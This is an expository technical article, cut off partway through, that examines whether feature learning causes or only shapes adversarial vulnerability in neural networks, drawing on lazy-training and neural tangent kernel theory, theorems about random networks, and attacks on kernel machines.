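# Does feature learning cause adversarial vulnerability or only shape it?

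## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, though the model got the original right. Demonstrations usually involve image classifiers. For example, a model might label an altered photograph of a car an aeroplane, even though the photograph looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers have known for more than a decade that neural networks have this weakness, but they still disagree about its cause.

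A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, and neurons come to respond to particular patterns, or "features". Several explanations of adversarial examples claim that training causes the vulnerability by building features that are accurate but fragile. But kernel machines, whose features never change, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and so are networks whose weights barely change during training. Whether this refutes the explanations depends on what "feature" and "cause" mean, and the literature uses both words loosely.

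### Measuring vulnerability

Take a task with two classes, +1 and −1. A classifier computes a number $f(x)$ from the input $x$ and predicts its sign, so it is wrong about an example with label $y$ whenever $y f(x) \le 0$. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, define two error rates on this basis, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$\text{clean error} = \Pr\big(y f(x) \le 0\big),$$

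$$\text{robust error} = \Pr\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r \text{ has } y f(x') \le 0\big).$$

Both probabilities are over new examples from the same source as the training data. The perturbation radius $r$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the respective errors. The attacker may leave $x$ unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

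How much change a radius allows depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Shifting each of 1,000 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 3.2 in $\ell_2$. Two papers can therefore describe the same network as robust and fragile without contradicting each other, if they use different radii or norms.

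To find a bad $x'$, attackers usually follow the gradient of the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to make small. The fast gradient sign method takes one step that pushes every coordinate by the full allowance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the allowed radius after each one. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, note that attacks of this family fool common networks with a probability close to 1. A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a stronger attack might have worked. Experiments report accuracy under particular attacks, which can overstate the true robust accuracy but never understate it. Theorems about robust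 error, by contrast, cover every perturbation within the radius.

Standard training minimises the average loss on the original examples. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, minimises the loss on the worst version of each example that the attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

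where $\theta$ stands for the weights. In practice PGD handles the inner maximisation, and ordinary training then proceeds on the perturbed examples. The method helps a good deal without closing the gap. In 2017 their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept more than 89 per cent.

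### Models whose features stay put

A kernel machine is the plainest model with fixed features. It stores the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and judges a new input by its similarity to each of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i \, K(x, x_i).$$

The designer chooses the similarity function $K$, called the kernel, in advance, and training sets only the coefficients $c_i$. Every such kernel can be written as $K(x,x') = \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$, where $\varphi(x)$ is a list of functions, possibly infinite. The machine is a linear model on that list, so training sets the weight of each function but doesn't change the functions themselves.

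A neural network can come to behave in the same way. Write $w$ for all its weights together and $w_0$ for their random starting values. As long as $w$ stays close to $w_0$, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Only $w-w_0$ changes during training. The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$, which measures how strongly each weight influences the output at the start of training, takes the place of $\varphi(x)$. For a single neuron with output $a\max(0, b\cdot x)$, the entry for $a$ is $\max(0,b\cdot x)$, and the entry for $b$ is $a x$ if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. Both entries use the starting values of $a$ and $b$, so as functions of $x$ they stay fixed during training.

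Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, stress that this approximate model is linear in the weights but usually not in $x$. This matters for adversarial examples because an attacker changes $x$, not the weights. Fixed features can still be steep functions of the input, so the expansion does not make the model robust.

The kernel that belongs to these gradient features is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

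$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and worked out its role in training. With squared error and very small steps, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

so that an error on training example $x_i$ shifts the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the kernel between them. In a network of ordinary size this kernel depends on the random draw of starting weights and changes as training goes on. Researchers call the kernel of a finite network at a given moment its empirical NTK. Jacot and colleagues proved that under a suitable scaling of the weights, and as the layers grow infinitely wide, the NTK settles on a definite limit and keeps that value throughout training.

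### How the scale of the output selects the regime

Making the network wide is one of several ways to produce this effect. Chizat and colleagues traced it to the scale of the output. Suppose a network computes $h(w,x)$, starts with $h(w_0,x)=0$, and uses $\alpha h(w,x)$ as its prediction. Suppose also that training has to raise the prediction on some input from 0 to 1, and that this takes a weight change of length 1 when $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha=100$, $h$ has to rise only to 0.01, which takes a weight change of about 0.01. The gradients barely change over so short a distance, so the features in the expansion barely change either. The error of the expansion also shrinks. It is proportional to the output scale times the square of the distance, so it falls to about $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$ of the error at $\alpha=1$.

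Their theorem puts this in general form. If the initial output is zero and the loss is divided by $\alpha^2$ to keep the speed of training comparable, then over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$, and the predictions of the real network and its linearised version differ by the same order. Both amounts are small when $\alpha$ is large, which is the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, which many papers call "rich", the weights move far enough to change the hidden features and the kernel substantially.

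The initial output needs to be zero because multiplying the output by 100 also multiplies whatever random function the network computed before training, and the weights would then have to move further to undo it. Chizat and colleagues avoid this by pairing each neuron with a copy whose output has the opposite sign, or by subtracting the initial output. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) separately analyzes models that keep the initial function and models that drop it, since a random function can itself be fragile and a lazy network may inherit that fragility.

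The scaling argument also explains the effect of width. In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of their sum, the neurons' random contributions mostly cancel at the start, which keeps the output moderate. Small coordinated changes add up, so a wide network needs very little movement from any one neuron. A factor $1/m$ removes this effect of width, and the neurons have to move noticeably. Wang and colleagues define the lazy regime as networks in which each neuron's incoming weights stay within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of their starting values, for some constant $C_0$. With $C_0=1$, 10,000 neurons and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, a weight vector of initial length around 28 moves by at most 0.01.

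Papers draw the line between the regimes in slightly different places. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) uses whether the NTK stays constant, and *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) uses whether the change in the hidden representations is vanishingly small. The lower layers still change during lazy training. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that each neuron's activity changes less as width grows, but the combined change stays significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) builds on the infinite-width case to define features that do evolve in the lazy regime. "No feature learning" therefore means only that individual neurons keep responding to what they responded to at the start and that the kernel stays as it was.

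"Feature learning" is also shorthand for everything outside the lazy regime, and the single label hides differences in how networks learn. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, used an output scale of this kind to move networks between the regimes and found distinct stages and strategies of learning. A result about one feature-learning network may therefore not hold for another whose features changed differently.

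The regimes also differ in clean accuracy, which complicates any comparison of their robustness. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of VGG-11 and ResNet on CIFAR-10, once in the usual way and once in the lazy regime, with $\alpha = 10^7$. Test accuracy for VGG-11 was 89.7 per cent in the usual regime and 61.7 per cent in the lazy one, and for ResNet it was 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. The lazy networks fitted even their training data poorly (VGG-11 reached 61.0 per cent training accuracy) because the linearised problem was badly conditioned, meaning that gradient descent makes very slow progress on parts of it. Other methods with unlearned features reached up to 84.2 per cent, so fixed features do not explain the whole shortfall. Because a model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, a gap in robust accuracy between a lazy network and an ordinary one may only reflect their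 difference in clean accuracy.

### Three things called a feature

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) use "features" to mean a network's hidden weights, which determine what each neuron responds to. Feature learning changes these weights. In the lazy regime, as they describe it, the features are not learned and stay at their random initial values.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, mean something much wider. For them a feature is any function $g$ from inputs to real numbers, whether or not a neuron computes it. After rescaling $g$ to mean zero and variance one, they call it useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the attacker:

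$$\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le r} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition and fails the robustness condition for every $\gamma$. Such data features can occur in simple data. For example, suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates, each equal to 0.05 times the label $y$ plus independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single coordinate barely predicts the label, but the average of all 1,000 has mean $0.05y$ and a standard deviation of about 0.032, so its sign matches the label about 94 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.1 against the label, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, changes the mean to $-0.05y$, and the match falls to about 6 per cent. The average is a feature of the data before any training, and even a linear classifier with no hidden neurons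 would rely on it.

Tsilivis and Kempe work with fixed kernel features. They split the NTK into eigenfunctions, whose weighted sum gives the model's prediction. The architecture, the distribution of the starting weights and the training inputs determine these functions before training begins. Each eigenfunction is a function of the input, so one can ask whether it is useful and whether it is robust, as Ilyas and colleagues do for data features.

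"Features cause adversarial examples" can mean three different things, depending on the kind of feature. For data features, it means that the dataset contains predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, and that accurate models learn them. A kernel machine can learn them as well as a deep network can, so vulnerable kernel machines, if they are evidence either way, support this claim. For hidden features, it means that training changed the hidden neurons in a way that made them fragile, which can't explain vulnerability in a network whose neurons did not change. For fixed kernel features, it means that the vulnerability comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the data, all of which are set before training starts. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, which isolated non-robust features in image data, are strong evidence for the claim about data features. They don't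 show whether a network has to change its hidden features to use such patterns.

### Three questions in place of "cause"

Researchers cannot directly observe features causing vulnerability, so "cause" also has to be defined by comparing models. Three comparisons are relevant.

*Is a model with fixed features also vulnerable?* If it is, adversarial examples can exist without feature learning. If vulnerability appeared only in models whose features move, the case that feature learning causes it would be nearly conclusive. Wang and colleagues prove that a class of lazy networks with one hidden layer is vulnerable, at a perturbation radius that shrinks as the input dimension grows.

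Fixed features do not condemn a model by themselves, however. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study regression, where the model predicts a number, and measure the squared gap between the prediction at the perturbed input and the true value at the original one. They show that the best achievable worst-case risk is of the order

$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}},$$

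where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the input dimension and $s$ the smoothness of the true function. The first term reflects how much the true function itself can vary within the radius, and no method can remove it. The second shrinks as data accumulate. A network with a fixed NTK attains this rate if training stops early. If training continues until the model fits noisy data exactly, the adversarial risk diverges. The kernel is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in how far the model went in fitting noise. This does not contradict the theorem of Wang and colleagues, which concerns classification by networks near a random starting function in high dimension. Hou and colleagues hold the dimension fixed, let the data grow, and start from zero output.

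Vulnerable kernel machines show that a model can be vulnerable without learning features, but they don't rule out feature learning as a cause of vulnerability in ordinary networks. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer even though people who never smoked also get it. Dohmatob and Bietti list random initialisation, the training algorithm and the data distribution as possible sources of vulnerability within one trained network. A network that has moved far from its starting weights has lost much of its initial random function, so its vulnerability need not have the same source as a lazy network's. Learned features could be the main source in ordinary networks, a minor one, or one that merely replaces another, and the existence of vulnerable kernel machines is compatible with all three.

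*Does moving the features add vulnerability that an attainable alternative would lack?* This comparison comes closer to showing whether feature learning is to blame. The alternative has to solve the same task about as well, and some workable training procedure has to reach it. Without the accuracy requirement, a classifier that gives every input the same label would qualify, because it is perfectly stable, though useless. A "yes" would show that standard training picks fragile features when sturdier ones were attainable. If no accurate and attainable model is more robust at the given radius, then the vulnerability comes from the task or the limits of the available methods, and the features only shape it.

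The answer can depend on what standard feature learning is compared with. For a particular kind of synthetic data, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training yields a network with near-zero robust accuracy, and that adversarial training of the same network makes its robust accuracy nearly perfect. They trace the difference to small fragile components that standard training adds to the hidden weights, and they call these one of the causes of adversarial examples. They also prove that the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK), whose features are fixed, cannot achieve meaningful robust accuracy at the same perturbation radius under any training algorithm. These results show that standard feature learning is harmful compared with adversarial training, but not that it is harmful compared with the fixed kernel, since both of those models fail.

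*Does changing the features remove the vulnerability?* An experimenter can test this by changing the hidden features of a vulnerable network. If the network becomes robust and keeps its clean accuracy, the vulnerability depended on the old features, or at least the new ones are enough to prevent it. If the features change thoroughly and the network is still as easy to fool, the source lies elsewhere, perhaps in the data or in how the last layer combines the features. Adversarial training is the usual intervention, but it adjusts every layer at once. Applying it to a model with fixed features, where it can change only the weights that combine them, partly checks how much of the benefit requires the features to change. Even if changing the features made the network robust, that would not settle where the vulnerability came from, because the network could have learned to suppress a weakness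 already present in its random starting weights.

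## Vulnerability in random and barely trained networks

A network at its random starting weights has learned no features, so any vulnerability comes from its architecture and the random weights. Such networks are very easy to fool. The basic reason applies even to a model with no hidden neurons.

### Why random weights give a steep function

Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, where $x$ has 784 coordinates, like an MNIST digit, and is scaled to length 1. Each coordinate of $w$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output $f(x)$ then has the same distribution, so its size is usually about 1 and exceeds 2 only about one time in twenty. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $w$, whose length is close to $\sqrt{784}=28$. A step of length $t$ directly against the gradient therefore lowers the output by about $28t$. An output of 1 reaches zero after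 a step of $1/28\approx 0.036$, so a step of 0.04, or 4 per cent of the input's length, flips its sign.

A step of 0.04 in a random direction would change the output by only about 0.04. With a step of the same size, the attacker changes the output 28 times as much by matching all 784 small input changes to the weights, so that their effects add up instead of cancelling. In $d$ dimensions this factor is $\sqrt d$, and the perturbation needed, as a fraction of the input's length, shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

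A network with hidden neurons is not linear in $x$, but for this argument it only has to be nearly linear over the short distance that the attacker travels. Suppose $f(x)>0$ and the attacker takes a step $\delta$ of length $t$ against the gradient. Then

$$f(x+\delta) \le f(x) - t\,\big(\|\nabla f(x)\| - \Delta\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change in the gradient within distance $t$ of $x$. The sign flips if the output is moderate, the gradient is long, and the gradient hardly changes along the way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved all three for random networks with one hidden layer. They see their result as confirming an early hypothesis of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

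Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, explain why the gradient stays long even though the neurons' random contributions to the output mostly cancel. A neuron's response to $x$ depends on its weight vector $w_i$ only through $w_i\cdot x$. The part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $x$, which spans the other 783 dimensions, is independent of that response. The gradient is a weighted sum of these weight vectors, so in almost every direction it behaves like a fresh random vector, just as in the linear model.

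The third condition is harder to show for ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0,z)$ and so have a kink at zero. A neuron's contribution to the gradient changes abruptly when the neuron switches on or off. A short step can switch a neuron only if its $z$ starts close to zero, which is true of few neurons. Bubeck and colleagues estimate that in 784 dimensions, a step of $1/28$ of the input's length switches a given neuron with a probability of at most about 13 per cent.

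### Which random networks the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind for the $\ell_2$ norm, for networks whose layers shrink sharply. Bubeck and colleagues then proved a similar result for wide networks with one hidden layer, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to several layers. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width. In each case, the perturbation's norm is on the order of $1/\sqrt d$ times the input's norm, up to slowly growing factors.

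| Theorem | Depth | Width | Neurons | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | For ReLU, from about $d\log^2 d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$; for smooth neurons, anything below exponential in $d$ | ReLU or smooth | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed depth | Each layer's width at most polynomial in any other's | ReLU | One gradient step |
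| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed depth | Widths grow with $d$, with no upper limit | Almost any non-constant function | One gradient step |

The limit on width matters because the theory of lazy training concerns very wide networks. Exponentially wide networks generalise like somewhat narrower ones, and Montanari and Wu show that they are also vulnerable. The upper bounds of 2021 therefore don't mark a width beyond which networks become robust. The result also applies to Gaussian processes, the random functions that such networks approach as the width goes to infinity.

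Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers, all of one suitably large width, is nearly constant. With probability at least 0.9, its outputs on any two inputs of length 1 differ by only a small fraction of their size, so every such input gets the same sign and no attack can succeed. In networks of fixed depth, the size of the perturbation that the theorem guarantees grows with the number of layers.

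Bubeck and colleagues also drew 100 random networks for each setting and tried 100 inputs on each, looking for a gradient step that would flip the sign of the output. For networks with one hidden layer, the attack worked on every input once the dimension and the width both exceeded 50. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, needed larger dimensions and widths before it worked on every input.

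These theorems differ from an older explanation, which attributes vulnerability to geometry. If a classifier assigns a fair share of a high-dimensional sphere to each class, almost every point on the sphere lies close to the boundary between classes. The classifier is then vulnerable on inputs spread evenly over the sphere, however its features arose. Daniely and Schacham point out that their theorem holds for any fixed input, and so for any distribution of inputs, including distributions on which some other classifier would be robust. Those distributions are the interesting ones, because people classify photographs without being fooled in this way.

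But a random network's output has nothing to do with the labels, so it has no clean accuracy to lose. Flipping its output does not strictly produce an adversarial example, since the network was right only by luck. Daniely and Schacham also tested trained networks in a small experiment. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with images scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 test images, they found an adversarial example within a few units. These distances are similar to those for random networks, but the trained networks had learned something, so the similarity does not show that the vulnerability has the same source.

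### From random weights to lazy training

Wang and colleagues carried the argument over to networks that have learned. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s \max(0, w_s\cdot x),$$

with output weights $a_s$ fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ at random, incoming weights that start as standard normal vectors, and inputs of length 1. Training may move each $w_s$ by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its starting value. The proof makes the same three estimates as before and checks that no movement of this size can spoil them.

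*The output stays moderate.* The random network's output is of order 1. Moving one neuron's weights by $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes its response to $x$ by at most that much. In the worst case all $m$ changes push the same way, and the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum turns the total into

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot m\cdot\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m} = C_0.$$

Training can therefore add at most $C_0$ to the output, whatever the width.

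*The gradient stays long.* Its length starts at order $\sqrt d$, and moving the weights affects it in two ways. First, the weight changes add a vector of length at most $C_0$, by the same sum, which is small compared with $\sqrt d$ in high dimension. Second, some neurons may switch on or off at $x$. Only neurons whose starting response was within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero can switch, and the proof bounds their number by a multiple of $\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons and $C_0=1$, that means roughly 100 neurons, or 1 per cent. Because their contributions point in random directions, together they account for about $\sqrt{0.01}$, or a tenth, of the original gradient's length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient's length is at least $\sqrt d/4$.

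*The gradient hardly changes during the step.* Both the input and the weights vary, so the proof has to count the neurons that could switch under either change. Over a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$, the gradient changes by much less than $\sqrt d$. This estimate requires the width $m$ to be at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

Together the estimates imply that one gradient step of order $1/\sqrt d$ flips the prediction. For a given input, with high probability over the starting weights, this holds simultaneously for all weights within the allowed distance of them. Standard training, adversarial training and an exhaustive search for the most robust weights would therefore all produce a vulnerable network if they stayed within that distance.

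The theorem applies to one input at a time, but averaging over inputs gives a bound on robust error. If the attack fails on each input with probability at most $\gamma$, then on average it fails on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the inputs, and the probability that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most $10\gamma$. So with probability at least $1-10\gamma$ over the starting weights, every network in the lazy neighbourhood has a robust error of at least 0.9 at a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$. This holds for any distribution of inputs of length 1. By comparison, a classifier that ignored its input would have a robust error of only 0.5 on a task with two equally common classes.

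The width conditions make this a result about very high dimensions. At $d=784$, the lower limit $d^{2.4}$ is about 8.8 million neurons, while $\exp(d^{0.24})$ is about 141. The upper limit also includes an unspecified constant, but if that constant were 1, no width would satisfy both conditions below about three million dimensions. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence comes from experiments.

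### The tests on MNIST

Wang and colleagues used only the zeros and ones from MNIST (12,665 training images and 2,115 test images), resized to various resolutions between 25 and 784 pixels. They first trained networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 neurons in the standard way, stopping if any neuron left the allowed neighbourhood, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Clean test error was below 1 per cent in every case, so the networks had learned the task. The smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction shrank like $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts, even though, at full resolution, the widths were far below the theorem's minimum.

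In the second set, they used PGD for both adversarial training and the test attacks. After each training step, they moved any weight vector that had left its neighbourhood back to the edge. With 1,000 neurons and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy fell sharply near a perturbation radius of $5/\sqrt d$, about 0.18 for a full-size image. The networks withstood smaller perturbations, but slightly larger ones reduced robust accuracy to zero.

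Wang and colleagues then fixed the radius at 0.2 and the dimension at 784 and varied how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy was zero when the weights had to stay close to their starting values. Once the weights could move beyond about $25/\sqrt m$, adversarial training produced networks that withstood the PGD attack completely. They suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

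*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, by Lee and Chung (2026), cites this work as having shown that the lazy regime is insufficient to explain robustness, and as a reason for moving to theories of feature learning. The cited experiment does not establish that the networks became robust because they could learn new features, since larger movement changes two things at once.

### New features or a larger output?

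If the weights can move further, neurons can change more in what they respond to. The learned output can also be larger, up to $C_0$ by the first estimate in the proof. The network's output still includes the random function it computed before training, which has a size of about 1 however long training lasts, but is steep. By the second estimate, nearly all of the gradient of order $\sqrt d$ comes from the starting weights. An attacker can use this steep random part to overturn a small learned output, but a larger one can withstand the same attack even if the hidden features have hardly changed.

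A rough calculation suggests that this effect is about the right size. About half the neurons are active on any given image, so the random function's gradient has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 20 for a full-size image, and an attack of length 0.2 shifts the random part by about 4. For the same reason, movement of $C_0/\sqrt m$ can add at most about $C_0/2$ to the output, which is 5 when $C_0=10$ and 12.5 when $C_0=25$. Even if every active neuron moves in the most helpful direction, almost no margin remains after the attack when $C_0=10$, while plenty remains when $C_0=25$. An attack of length $5/\sqrt d$ shifts the random part by about 3.5 whatever the value of $d$, which would also explain why the drop in robust accuracy follows $1/\sqrt d$. The figures of 5 and 12.5 are upper limits, since no single movement of the weights is ideal for every image, so the calculation shows only that the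 size of the output could have produced the pattern.

The tests with standard training support the same conclusion. As Wang and colleagues raised $C_0$, the perturbation needed to flip a prediction grew, but so did the length of the gradient. A longer gradient alone would make the networks easier to fool. If the function is nearly linear over the distance of the attack, the output must have grown faster than the gradient.

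The threshold of $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.79 for 1,000 neurons. Before training, a neuron's response to an image of length 1 is typically about 1, so a movement of 0.79 leaves room for a real change of feature. For a million neurons the same formula gives 0.025, which leaves very little. If the threshold kept this form at such widths, robust accuracy would return while each neuron still responded to almost the same patterns as at the start. Those networks would still be lazy by Wang and colleagues' definition, with a larger constant $C_0$. This is consistent with the theorem, because the perturbation size it guarantees to be sufficient grows with $C_0$ and can exceed a fixed radius.

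Distance from the starting weights is an unreliable measure of feature learning. Wang and colleagues note that multiplying all the incoming weights by a positive number changes no prediction, so their theorem also covers networks outside the neighbourhood that are scaled copies of networks inside it. Doubling every weight vector in a 784-dimensional network moves each one by about 28, far more than any movement in these experiments, but the neurons still respond to the same patterns and the network is exactly as easy to fool.

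A cleaner test would start the networks from zero output, as Chizat and colleagues did, and compare fixed features with features that change during training. Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover such networks, because they lack the large gradient that the proof depends on. Other evidence bears on whether fixed features are fragile on their own, such as Dohmatob and Bietti's separate measurement of the initialisation term and Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for the NTK on sparse data.

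### The dispute over adversarial training near initialisation

Two earlier results seem to suggest the opposite. Gao and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that adversarial training of very wide networks converges while the weights stay near their starting values. If adversarial training succeeds there, it seems unlikely that every network near those starting values is vulnerable.

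Wang and colleagues reply to Gao and colleagues on three points. First, Gao and colleagues assume without proof that a robust classifier exists near the starting weights. If the differences between the two set-ups are unimportant, the theorem of Wang and colleagues suggests that this assumption is false. Second, Gao and colleagues bound only the *excess* robust error, which is the gap between the trained network and the best network near the starting weights. If that best network has a robust error of 0.9, a training method can come within 0.01 of it and still produce a network that fails on about 90 per cent of inputs under attack. Third, the bound applies only to training examples, not to new ones.

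The second point is enough to resolve the apparent contradiction, since a method can converge to the best available network even when none of the available networks is good. The first is less secure, because it depends on which differences between the set-ups matter. Wang and colleagues list smooth versus non-smooth neurons and tied versus untied output weights, and call these differences potentially unimportant. But tying the output weights could matter a great deal. If it means that neurons come in identical pairs with opposite output weights, the random initial function cancels to zero, and so does the large gradient on which the theorem depends. The neighbourhoods may also differ in size. The theorem holds $C_0$ fixed as the dimension grows, so a convergence result that lets the weights move further as the task gets harder could include networks the theorem does not cover.

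### Directions that the data never use

Random starting weights can also survive in networks that are not lazy. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that fill only part of the input space. Suppose one pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's incoming weights is a weighted sum of training images, so its entry for that pixel is always zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves the neuron's weight on that pixel at its random starting value.

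The same holds for any direction at right angles to all the data. Let the inputs have $d$ coordinates and lie in a subspace of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ unused directions. Inside the subspace the weights may move as far as training takes them, and the hidden features may change completely. Outside it, every neuron keeps its random component. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons and fixed output weights, Melamed and colleagues prove that with high probability the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

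$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ is the number of neurons active on the input. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35. Melamed and colleagues consider inputs of length about $\sqrt d$, or 100 when $d$ is 10,000. If the network were linear along the way, a push of about 6 would cancel an output of 2.

A large gradient does not guarantee that following it will flip the output's sign, because the gradient may change before the output reaches zero. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately, by construction, that a sign-flipping perturbation exists. To lower a positive output, the attacker sums the unused components of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracts those of all neurons with positive output weights. Moving in the resulting direction raises the input to the first group of neurons without raising the input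 to the second. Apart from its sign and length, the perturbation is the same for every input.

This second theorem needs far more unused directions than neurons, about 4,000 for a network with 10 neurons and 10,000 input coordinates. It therefore applies to narrow networks, while the theorem of Wang and colleagues requires a width of at least $d^{2.4}$, and neither covers the networks in between. Real images also satisfy the assumption only roughly. Melamed and colleagues report that 86 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST and 153 for 95 per cent, but some of the remaining directions also carry variance, so training does reach them, though weakly.

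They also show that smaller starting weights or sufficiently strong $\ell_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can make the network more robust to perturbations outside the subspace. Both reduce the random components that remain after training, because smaller starting weights leave less behind and the penalty shrinks even the weights that the data don't affect. Smaller starting weights can also make training less lazy, which changes how the network learns inside the subspace. However, the network learns nothing from the data in the unused directions, whether training is lazy or not, so any gain in robustness there comes from weaker random weights.

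This source of vulnerability differs from the useful non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Every real input has the value zero along an unused direction, so that direction cannot correlate with the label, and perturbing an image along it brings the image no closer to examples of another class. Where the theorem's conditions hold, a network could learn excellent features for every image in the dataset and still be vulnerable to this attack.

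## Non-robust features inside a fixed kernel

A perturbation along an unused direction exploits weights that training did not change. An attacker can also exploit patterns that help a model classify. Kernel machines, whose features never change, can show whether the data alone are enough to produce this second weakness.

Gradient attacks on kernel machines are about as old as those on deep networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, attacked support vector machines, which classify by a weighted sum of kernel similarities plus a constant. For the common kernel $K(x,x_i)=\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2)$, the gradient is

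$$\nabla_x K(x,x_i) = -2\gamma\,K(x,x_i)\,(x-x_i).$$

When the attacker follows the gradient, each stored example of the input's own class pushes the input away, and each example of the other class pulls it closer. Distant examples have almost no influence because the kernel $K$ falls off quickly with distance. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, then used it to easily evade detectors of malicious PDF files. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments (2014)* adds that an attacker who doesn't know the classifier can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead.

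These attacks show that an attacker can manipulate a kernel machine's output, but not that invisible changes are enough, since a malicious file does not have to look unchanged to a person. They also don't show whether the attacker exploits real patterns in the data or accidents of the fitted model.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations carry information about the classes. They trained a network on ordinary images. For each training image, they chose a target class and looked for a small perturbation that made the network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

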